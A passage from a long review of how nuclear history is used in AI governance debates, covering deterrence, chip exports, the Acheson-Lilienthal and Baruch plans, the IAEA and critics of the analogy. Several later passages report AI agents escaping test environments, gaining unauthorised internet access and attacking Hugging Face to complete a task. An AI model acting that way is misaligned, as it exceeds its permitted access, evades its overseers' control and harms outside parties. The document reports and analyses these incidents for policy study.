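*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence than these critics. It argues that racing makes each side speed up while mutual deterrence slows both down, which could be worthwhile if there were strong evidence of an approaching catastrophe. But it also argues that deterrence is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently and could lead to military escalation. Missiles would be the only credible threat left if companies became good at resisting cyberattacks and other covert sabotage.

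This is why Hendrycks and Khoja discourage states from hardening their projects. A government may find that advice hard to follow, since the weaknesses that allow sabotage would also leave its most valuable technology open to theft. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They argue that a rival that sabotages a state's attempt at total dominance is defending itself against an aggressor. But each side could sincerely see the other as the aggressor. An American company might believe it was developing medicines while Chinese officials believed they were stopping a weapon.

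Some specialists in deterrence are sceptical of the whole discussion. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM as an example of the hype about how AI will affect relations between nuclear powers.

### Amodei's comparison and Nvidia's answer

The same concern about strategic advantage is behind a public dispute over chips. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to Chinese customers, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the US government was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue. Weeks later, Amodei attacked the decision in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (20 January 2026), he says, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

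TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales to China is like* gives a longer version of Amodei's remark, in which he adds "and bragging, oh yeah, Boeing made the case". He seems to be mocking the idea that America wins whenever its rivals buy American parts.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered in mid-April on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," he said, according to NDTV, and he called the analogy "lousy" and "illogical". In May, Tom's Hardware reported that he had told a class at Stanford University that comparing his company's processors to atomic bombs was "stupid". Huang also called China an adversary and said he wanted the United States to win, but he disagrees with Amodei about how to do that. He thinks export controls have backfired and that talks between American and Chinese researchers would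 be safer than treating China as an enemy.

Both men have money at stake, because Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. The two companies had already clashed over export controls in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’ after the AI lab claimed*, describes Nvidia's response to Anthropic's claim that smugglers had carried chips into China in fake baby bumps.

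Amodei's comparison is poor if taken literally. A chip is an ingredient, closer to enriched uranium than to a finished bomb, and most buyers want it for ordinary work. But his underlying argument can be made without the comparison, so calling the analogy illogical does not refute it. If a shortage of chips limits how many of his imagined geniuses China can run, selling it more chips raises the limit. Chinese policy might matter more in practice, since TechSpot also mentions reports that Chinese customs officials were blocking H200 shipments and telling companies to avoid the chips where they could.

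### A club to limit the spread

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, published on the website Lawfare in July 2024, proposes a gentler way to limit the spread of advanced AI. The name echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, which offered peaceful nuclear technology under international rules. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, wants the United States and its allies to form a club whose members make three commitments.

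Members would regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards. They would share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, for example through cheap access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. To stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement, they would control chip exports, access to large amounts of cloud computing, and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe compares the early form of the club to COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

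Under this bargain, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries would accept limits in return for civilian technology. Each government would apply the standards itself, and experts and other members would check its work. Enforcement would rely mostly on the threat of expulsion, since a country that broke the rules could lose its supply of chips.

O'Keefe warns that a country might join the club, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. Offering access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers would be safer, because the provider could switch it off, but it would leave the recipient dependent on the club. Hatz notes a related criticism that a club of advanced states could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

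China is a bigger problem. O'Keefe leaves open whether it should be a member, but accepts that if China learned to make its own advanced chips, the club would be much weaker without it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading further. If the same holds for AI, China may not want to join a club designed to preserve an American lead until that lead shrinks.

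### Accidents as a product of the race

Most people who hold this view take accidents seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could end with nobody in control of the resulting system, because people would supervise very little of the work. They say that even allies of the country responsible would have good reason to be alarmed. But they expect such an accident to result from a state racing for dominance, so preventing the race would also make the accident less likely.

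Rohin Shah expected this shared danger to make rivals careful. A strategist would reply that a government may accept some risk of catastrophe if it thinks the alternative is certain defeat. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz also reviews, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

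However, racing cannot explain every accident. A country with no competitors would still have to control what it built, and export controls would not help with that. O'Keefe's plan allows for this, because its first commitment is to regulate the club's own developers. He admits that researchers do not yet know how to control AI agents that are smarter than people, so the club's members could agree to enforce a safety standard before anyone knew what it should require.

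## The view that civilian and military use need joint control

O'Keefe's plan combines safety rules with export controls because neither is enough alone. The same is true of nuclear technology. A well-run reactor can still supply a weapons programme, and a country that signs a ban on nuclear weapons can keep the civilian plants that would let it break the ban quickly. Some people conclude that the link between peaceful and military use is the main problem and that one body must therefore govern both. The fullest statement of this view dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb.

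### Why inspection would not be enough

In January 1946 the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee assigned the study to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a government-owned power company, the Tennessee Valley Authority. Three others were company executives, and the fifth was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. They expected only to list some options, but after seven weeks of almost full-time work they all agreed on a single plan.

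*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, began with the most common idea at the time, which was to ban atomic weapons and send inspectors to check that nobody was making them. It concluded that this would fail, mainly because countries would still compete to develop a technology they could easily turn to weapons. A state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme, even if both had signed the treaty sincerely. This rivalry would be hard to police because peaceful and weapons programmes involve the same steps for much of their course. If a treaty bans only the bomb, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant still has to work out what its owner means to do with the product.

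Inspection would require a large staff. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it through porous barriers as a gas. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. They would also see industrial secrets, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anyone.

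The consultants doubted that good scientists would want to be inspectors. The job consisted largely of looking for evidence of bad faith, and they thought it might attract the sort of man who had once joined a Prohibition squad. This mattered because inspectors who knew less than the operators would not recognise a new way of making bomb material.

### What the international authority would own

The consultants still wanted inspection, but they wanted to make it easier and remove the rivalry that would defeat it. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would control the world's uranium, run the mines and enrichment plants, and operate the reactors that made plutonium. No country or company could legally do any of these things. An inspector who found anyone else's uranium mine would not need to establish its purpose, because the mine itself would be illegal.

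Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved one of a bomb maker's three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. They also called a plant dangerous if small alterations would let it do one of these.

| Activity | Who could do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | The Authority only | Every route to a bomb starts here |
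| Enriching uranium, or making and separating plutonium | The Authority only | These produce bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | It is a step towards a weapon, but the Authority has to know what is possible |
| Running power reactors on treated fuel | Countries and companies, with a licence and some supervision | Turning stolen fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
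| Running small research reactors and using radioactive tracers | Countries and companies, with little supervision | The amounts of material are too small |

The Authority would also develop nuclear power. Its reactors would produce electricity as a by-product, and the consultants expected them to supply about half of all nuclear power, leaving the rest to national and private operators. The consultants thought this work would attract scientists whom a police force could not, and help the Authority know more than anyone trying to evade its controls. The Authority could also plan its operations to make checking easier, for example by not mining deposits whose output would be hard to audit.

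The licensed power reactors depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing something into uranium-235 or plutonium so that it would still run a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. Within two weeks of publication, a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that Manhattan Project scientists had met to consider how much safety denaturing provided. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of these negotiations written for people working on AI, say that denaturing is not technically possible. This is too strong for uranium, because mixing uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 gives ordinary reactor fuel, which a bomb maker would have to enrich again. But they are right about plutonium. Plutonium of any quality can work in a weapon, so a licensed reactor that ran on it would have been less safe than the consultants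 believed.

Sharing a technology's benefits under such a scheme might persuade countries to follow the rules, or it might mainly give more of them the means to break the rules. The Authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles across several countries, with at most a token guard, so a host government could have seized the ones on its territory. The consultants accepted this risk because a seizure would be an obvious warning and other countries would have similar plants within their own borders. The plan deliberately spread the capability and relied on that balance to discourage anyone from using it.

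### How the Baruch Plan changed the proposal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. In his 14 June speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous activities, but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the rules. The five permanent members of the Security Council would be unable to veto this punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

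Baruch thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, whereas one that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He worried that sharing the technology would therefore remove most of the delay that protected other countries, and he wanted the threat of punishment to protect them instead.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe two other changes. Baruch gave private industry responsibility for mining and refining, although his speech left the exact arrangements open. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

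Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so this was as one-sided as the American survey. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

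### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with much better diplomacy. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Many officials in Washington wanted to keep the bomb because the United States had too few troops to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. They also expected the American monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948, a year before the first Soviet test.

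A more general obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. The two sides also had to make their concessions in some order, and any order would have left one of them weaker for a while. Baruch's fight over the veto was probably a distraction from these problems. As Wallace pointed out, a veto would not stop other countries from responding however they liked to a great power that broke the treaty, including by going to war.

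The failed negotiation suggests that shared benefits can only do so much to persuade a government to accept international ownership, though Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that one failure can't show such ownership is impossible. The Authority was offering electricity and research to a government that expected to have its own bomb within a few years. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If so, more generous benefits would not have helped much. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

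### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the time Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech in 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs. He asked for much less than Baruch had. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation, but they would keep their weapons and plants. According to Röhrlich, Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and slow the spread of weapons, but he also wanted to make nuclear development respectable, draw attention away from its military side and shape the new international order.

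The result was the IAEA. Its founding statute gives it the task of spreading the benefits of atomic energy and, as far as it can, making sure that nobody uses its help for military purposes. These aims resemble those of the 1946 Authority, but the IAEA does not own the dangerous plants, and ownership would have made the inspectors' job manageable.

The NPT offers countries help with nuclear energy in exchange for accepting inspection. Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, and other countries may supply them only if those safeguards apply. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries that have the technology to help them. Governments disagree about how far that right extends, but the treaty does not ban enrichment or reprocessing, so a country can build an enrichment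 plant, declare it and let inspectors in. Because the plant is no longer a warning in itself, outsiders have to judge what it is for, which the 1946 consultants wanted to avoid.

They had said such a system would offer no security. According to Röhrlich, countries chose the weaker system because they could agree on its measures, although more reliable ones were available. Backovsky and Bryson (2023), in *Going Nuclear?*, call the IAEA and the wider nonproliferation system one of the most successful cases of international governance of a new technology. Researchers still dispute whether civilian aid helped some countries towards the bomb.

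Many countries have complained that the bargain is unequal. The treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. They keep their weapons, and Article III does not require them to accept inspections. The disarmament talks they promised in return have no deadline. India never joined, and its governments have called the treaty discriminatory.

Some developing countries also complain that the main suppliers restrict exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, which they say denies them what Article IV promised. The suppliers have a good reason, because this equipment can make bomb material. But tighter restrictions also reduce what countries gain by accepting inspections and what they would lose by leaving the treaty.

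### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They proposed an international authority that could inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers released their systems. Because the proposal is mostly about inspection, it would do little to spread the capability and gives governments little incentive to comply beyond their own fear of the technology. The countries with the most to inspect, the United States and China, already have advanced AI and would not need an agency to supply it.

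Several nuclear specialists advised against copying the IAEA closely, but Backovsky and Bryson defend it as a model and want the United States to lead AI governance without monopolising it. Their account of the Global Partnership on AI shows how little countries may agree to. France and Canada launched it with other governments in 2020, and by 2023 it had 29 members. The first Trump administration insisted on terms of reference that steered it away from developing AI norms and ruled out work on national defence. A body with those limits can share research but can't address the link between civilian and military use.

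Harry Law and Lewis Ho examined whether a dual mandate like the IAEA's could work for AI. The 1946 consultants thought the two tasks would support each other, because an agency that ran reactors would know what to look for in other people's. An AI agency would need similar expertise, and might have to build its own frontier models to get it.

An AI agency would also have less to offer. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI and that people already use it around the world. A country that can rent a good model from a company has little reason to accept inspections to get one from an agency. The agency could offer the most advanced models or large amounts of cheap computing power, but a country would need the same things to build something dangerous.

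O'Keefe's suggestion to run the models on somebody else's computers partly solves this problem, but it would work best with countries that could not build such models themselves. It would not give the United States or China much reason to comply.

### International control of AI

Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues go further and revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. According to Hatz, they accept that such control would intrude on national sovereignty and has no modern precedent, but argue that new technologies may need a solution on that scale.

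Sharing would be riskier with AI than it was in the 1946 plan. A government that seized an Authority plant would still have had months of work ahead, whereas one that seized a data centre holding an advanced model's weights might be able to use the model the same day. Placing copies in several countries to keep a balance would give each host the capability, while keeping the only copy in one country would give that host the kind of advantage that the 1946 consultants wanted nobody to have.

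Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss a less drastic option called "NPT+", which combines limits on the spread of a technology with rules on how the countries that have it may use it. This might answer part of the complaint about unequal treatment, since the rules would bind the leading countries too. But those countries would have to believe that their rivals were obeying, which is hard because a government can misuse a model without outsiders seeing it.

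Newer proposals tend to emphasise either sharing or restraint. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and stressed that developing countries should benefit from AI. Many governments might join such a body, but unless members accept some limits in return, sharing AI just spreads the technology without securing compliance.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 takes the opposite approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned very large training runs and monitored the chips that could carry them out. Like the 1946 plan, the agreement would prohibit the activity whatever its purpose, so even a run meant only to develop medicines would be a violation. It would avoid spreading dangerous capabilities, but it would work only if both governments feared superintelligence more than they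 feared each other.

Campaigners disagree about how hard joint control would be. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the failure of the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty. It argues that the sovereignty they give up in arms control is largely symbolic, so agreements should make the concession politically easier. But inspectors would have learned real Soviet military secrets, which suggests the loss can be more than symbolic. AI inspectors might likewise learn how a rival trains its best models.

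Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this, since the IAEA exists and the Atomic Development Authority was never created. But the NPT came after five countries had built the bomb, and it mainly limited who else could build it. A similar agreement on AI could stop more countries from building a dangerous system, but it would come too late to prevent an accident with the first one.

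## The view that the nuclear comparison misleads

Proposals for reactor-style licensing, deterrence by sabotage and joint control of AI are all based on some part of nuclear history. Critics think that history is a bad guide to AI, but they disagree about why. Some say the comparison makes AI sound like a weapon, which exaggerates the danger and draws attention away from ordinary regulation. Others think AI may be very dangerous and worry that the comparison makes it look easier to control than it is. The disagreement affects policy, because the first group will want lighter rules and the second may want stricter ones.

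### AI as a general-purpose technology

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, not a weapon. The most important political use of fission has been the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI will probably have mostly commercial uses, and armed forces will often use it for jobs other than fighting, such as helping officers make decisions.

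The essay accepts that AI might help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction, though it calls this uncertain. It points out that more physics PhDs also make it easier for a country to build such weapons, and that nobody regulates doctorates as weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, whereas a model with the same knowledge could help thousands of people at once.

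The essay also argues that AI brings advantages by degrees. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. AI is more like the combustion engine, because a better version brings more advantage but an ordinary one is still useful. The essay concedes that superintelligence might change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and Khoja base their case for deterrence on that possibility. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI progress will suddenly speed up, which the history of nuclear weapons cannot settle.

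*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that treating AI like a nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

A technology with many uses can still be dangerous. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Banning such a system would do far more harm than banning bombs, because it would also stop the useful work, and that is a good reason to choose controls carefully.

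### Private companies and the lack of a Hiroshima

Companies build most AI, unlike the atomic bomb, which governments built. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and only two from governments. American officials have adopted the nuclear comparison anyway. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) cites a 2024 report to Congress that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

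Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the development of AI and of the atomic bomb "polar opposites", because the US government started and supervised the bomb project, understood the science, and controlled the technology afterwards. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), the historian Adam Tooze describes today's leading figures in AI as businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and called for limits on the pace of development, people immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their companies.

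Governments can still regulate private companies, or even take them over. But unlike the American government in 1945, they would start out knowing less about the technology than the companies do.

The critics also think governments lack a shared fear of AI. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) argues that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Stewart thought nobody had yet shown a credible way for AI to destroy the world. Klyman and Piliero see nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) found no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Afina and Lewis worried that talk of extinction was distracting people from harms that AI already causes,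 especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

There is now more evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay that Minval Politika published in Russian as *Foreign Affairs*, argues that these reports are unlikely to create lasting political pressure because the incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage.

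But Hiroshima did less to produce agreement than this argument suggests. The Baruch Plan failed at the UN 16 months later, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not follow until 1968. The bombing caused widespread fear, but it also showed the Soviet Union the power of a weapon it did not have. An AI disaster might likewise convince governments that AI is powerful long before it convinces them to share control.

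### Software and inspectors

Afina and Lewis explain that plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium leave measurable traces, so a routine nuclear inspection can expose secret work from tiny amounts of material. Software leaves no comparable traces. Klyman and Piliero add that outsiders can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, but can do very little about a model once its developer has released it openly. Users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it further on dangerous data.

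AI Frontiers describes the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. According to the essay, AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but smuggling and China's own chip industry could weaken control over them. Export controls would then only delay the spread of advanced AI, and governments would need to decide how to use the extra time.

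Even perfect control of the best chips might leave much of the danger in place. Models slightly behind the frontier, which anyone can download, may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. If so, controlling a small group of companies or machines would not be worthwhile.

How much this matters depends on the danger. Fraudsters need only a decent model, so controls on the best chips will hardly affect them. But people who fear the first system to escape human control, or the first to give one country a decisive lead, are worried about the most advanced models. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments could limit who builds these models, since few countries make the necessary chips, but doubt that anyone could stop the models from spreading afterwards.

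### How well nuclear controls worked

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today. AI policymakers hope to copy this success. According to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the Foreign Affairs essay, the essay attributes much of this success to pressure from the superpowers, high costs and domestic politics, though people often credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspectors.

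South Korea and Taiwan gave up early nuclear weapons programmes after the United States threatened to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the expense, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to resist outside pressure and built nuclear weapons.

The essay also attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck. During the 1962 missile crisis, American officials planned an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear forces in Cuba, and the crew of a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at the US Navy.

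Other critics have a higher opinion of the nuclear system. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards work extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Klyman and Piliero think policymakers can only hope for a fraction of the same success with AI. These critics object to copying the system because it relied on things AI lacks, whereas the Foreign Affairs essay objects partly because the system never worked as well as people think.

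The essay may separate institutions from pressure too sharply. The United States can press an ally harder if it has signed a treaty and inspectors can show that it is cheating. But if the pressure mattered most, an AI agency with the IAEA's powers would not achieve the IAEA's results by itself. China does not depend on American protection as South Korea and Taiwan did.

### Who decides, and who keeps control

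Gibbons, writing in the security journal War on the Rocks, finds the comparison useful in one respect, because it shows the danger of giving one person too much responsibility. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic likewise make decisions about releasing models that could harm millions of people, although the harm would come later, when others misused the models.

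The comparison fails because company heads face weaker checks on these decisions than presidents do. Voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and military officers can refuse their illegal orders. Company heads answer to investors, and Gibbons sees few consequences for them when they depart from their public missions. She wants oversight and regulation that apply to every company involved.

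This would depend on the government wanting restraint. Gibbons herself describes how Anthropic lost a Department of Defense contract because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which courts found unlawful.

Gibbons's criticism of the comparison on safety goes in the opposite direction from AI Frontiers'. The Department of Defense uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. States guard their warheads closely, but AI companies make money by spreading their models widely. Models can be hard to control even before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment set up an unauthorised message board, found a way onto the internet, and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help them finish their task.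 Gibbons concludes that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI. If the models are as dangerous as some experts claim, she thinks they should receive the same protection as nuclear weapons, but she questions whether that is possible.

Gibbons also examines the Manhattan Project as a model for AI policy. She recalls that Albert Einstein later regretted signing the August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942, so for most of the project the United States was racing a rival that had dropped out. A government that calls AI a new Manhattan Project could make the same mistake if it doesn't check what its rival is doing.

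### What the critics would do instead

The AI Frontiers essay recommends relying mainly on rules for particular uses of AI. Governments could update the bodies that already cover consumer products, bank loans and weapons testing. The essay also recommends international standards like those for civil aviation. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments, under a regulator similar to the US Food and Drug Administration. They also suggest creating an international body to gather evidence, like the UN's climate panel.

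Klyman and Piliero focus on how states behave, since states can limit their conduct even when they cannot stop each other from acquiring a technology. In 2015, for example, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property. Klyman and Piliero want a similar pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They would also have states notify each other of AI incidents or large training runs, adapting the Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider governing AI at home more urgent than building international frameworks.

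In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and recover from it. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a criminal, so the better defences are email filters, secure browsers and staff training.

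Resilience works best when attacks are frequent and survivable, because defenders can learn from each one. It offers less protection against an engineered pandemic, where the first attack might kill millions. Rules for particular uses can also miss AI systems that have not yet been put to use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so rules about AI in banks or hospitals would not have covered them.

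### Which comparison the criticisms damage

Most of these criticisms target the comparison with the bomb and the treaties that control its spread. They do less to weaken the comparison with reactor safety.

| Criticism | Comparison with the bomb | Comparison with reactors |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many uses | Serious: a ban would also stop ordinary work | Partial: a regulator could license developers, but could not judge every use |
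| Private companies lead | Serious for a new Manhattan Project | Weak: private companies also run reactors, under licence |
| Governments disagree about the danger | Serious: treaties need other countries to join | Weaker: a country can regulate its own developers, though they might move abroad |
| AI's value rises by degrees | Serious, unless superintelligence brings a lasting lead | Weak: safety rules do not depend on strategic value |
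| Software is easy to copy | Serious for safeguards | Partial: nobody can shut down every copy of a released model |
| Luck and pressure limited the spread of weapons | Serious: copying the institutions may not copy the result | Weak: reactor safety has a separate record |

The American experience supports the distinction. In 1957, more than 20 years before Three Mile Island, Congress required nuclear operators to carry insurance, so it did not need a major American reactor accident to pass safety law. Some of the critics' own proposals also resemble reactor regulation. The FDA, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, makes a company show that its product is safe enough before it can go ahead. Klyman and Piliero want rigorous risk assessments before companies deploy advanced models, and Gibbons suggests that delaying releases may be necessary to protect the public.

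But these critics mostly leave alone the reactor comparison's own weakness, the lack of reliable failure rates for AI.

### The case for keeping the comparison

Hatz defends the comparison in her review of 43 works. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports that dealt mainly with AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history. She excluded works that didn't examine a nuclear case closely enough or made no recommendations for AI. This selection favours writers who had already found lessons in nuclear history, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of how often it misleads people.

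Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She finds that researchers in these areas use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology.

The nuclear comparison provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. It also provides warnings. Ord (2022) notes that all five major powers in the Second World War tried to build the bomb, which lets historians compare what worked. He accepts that AI is not a weapon and that companies may lead its development. But according to Hatz, he still concludes from the Soviet spies' penetration of the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because secrets would leak and rivals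 would be close behind.

Klyman and Piliero use nuclear history in the same way, despite their criticisms. They want the United States and China to share AI safety technology, as the Americans shared the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. However, Hatz cites research by Ding, which found that sharing more complex safety technology took close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

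Finally, Hatz argues that nuclear history widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Governments seriously considered international ownership of atomic energy in 1946, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as absurd. However, the same history can make dangerous policies respectable. Officials can take either the Acheson-Lilienthal Report or the Manhattan Project as their model, and Wright chose the Manhattan Project.

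## How reactor accidents and nuclear weapons compare in harm

People who compare AI to the bomb usually assume that nuclear weapons are a greater danger than reactors. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, points out that even if nuclear power were completely clean and safe, governments would still have to regulate nuclear weapons and try to prevent nuclear war. Her example doesn't settle how the danger from weapons compares with the danger from real reactors, which sometimes melt down.

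### Deaths from reactor accidents

Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's health, but Chernobyl killed 30 people within weeks. According to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, two workers died in the explosion, followed by 28 of the 134 staff and firefighters with acute radiation sickness. Many children then drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. The UN's radiation committee, UNSCEAR, has linked radiation to about a quarter, or roughly 4,800, of the 19,233 thyroid cancers later found in people who were children at the time. Fifteen of these patients had died by 2005. Our World in Data uses typical survival rates to estimate that between 96 and 385 will eventually die of the disease.

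Estimates of thousands of deaths come from models that multiply the total radiation dose a population received by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2006) puts the average European's dose from Chernobyl at about 0.0005 sieverts over 20 years, compared with about 0.02 from natural sources. Across 570 million people, that comes to 285,000 person-sieverts. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011) uses a risk of 0.057 cancer deaths per person-sievert, based on a review by the US National Academy of Sciences. Multiplying the two gives about 16,000 deaths, which is also what Cardis and colleagues predict from a more detailed model.

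| People counted | Predicted cancer deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas | 4,000 | Cardis and colleagues |
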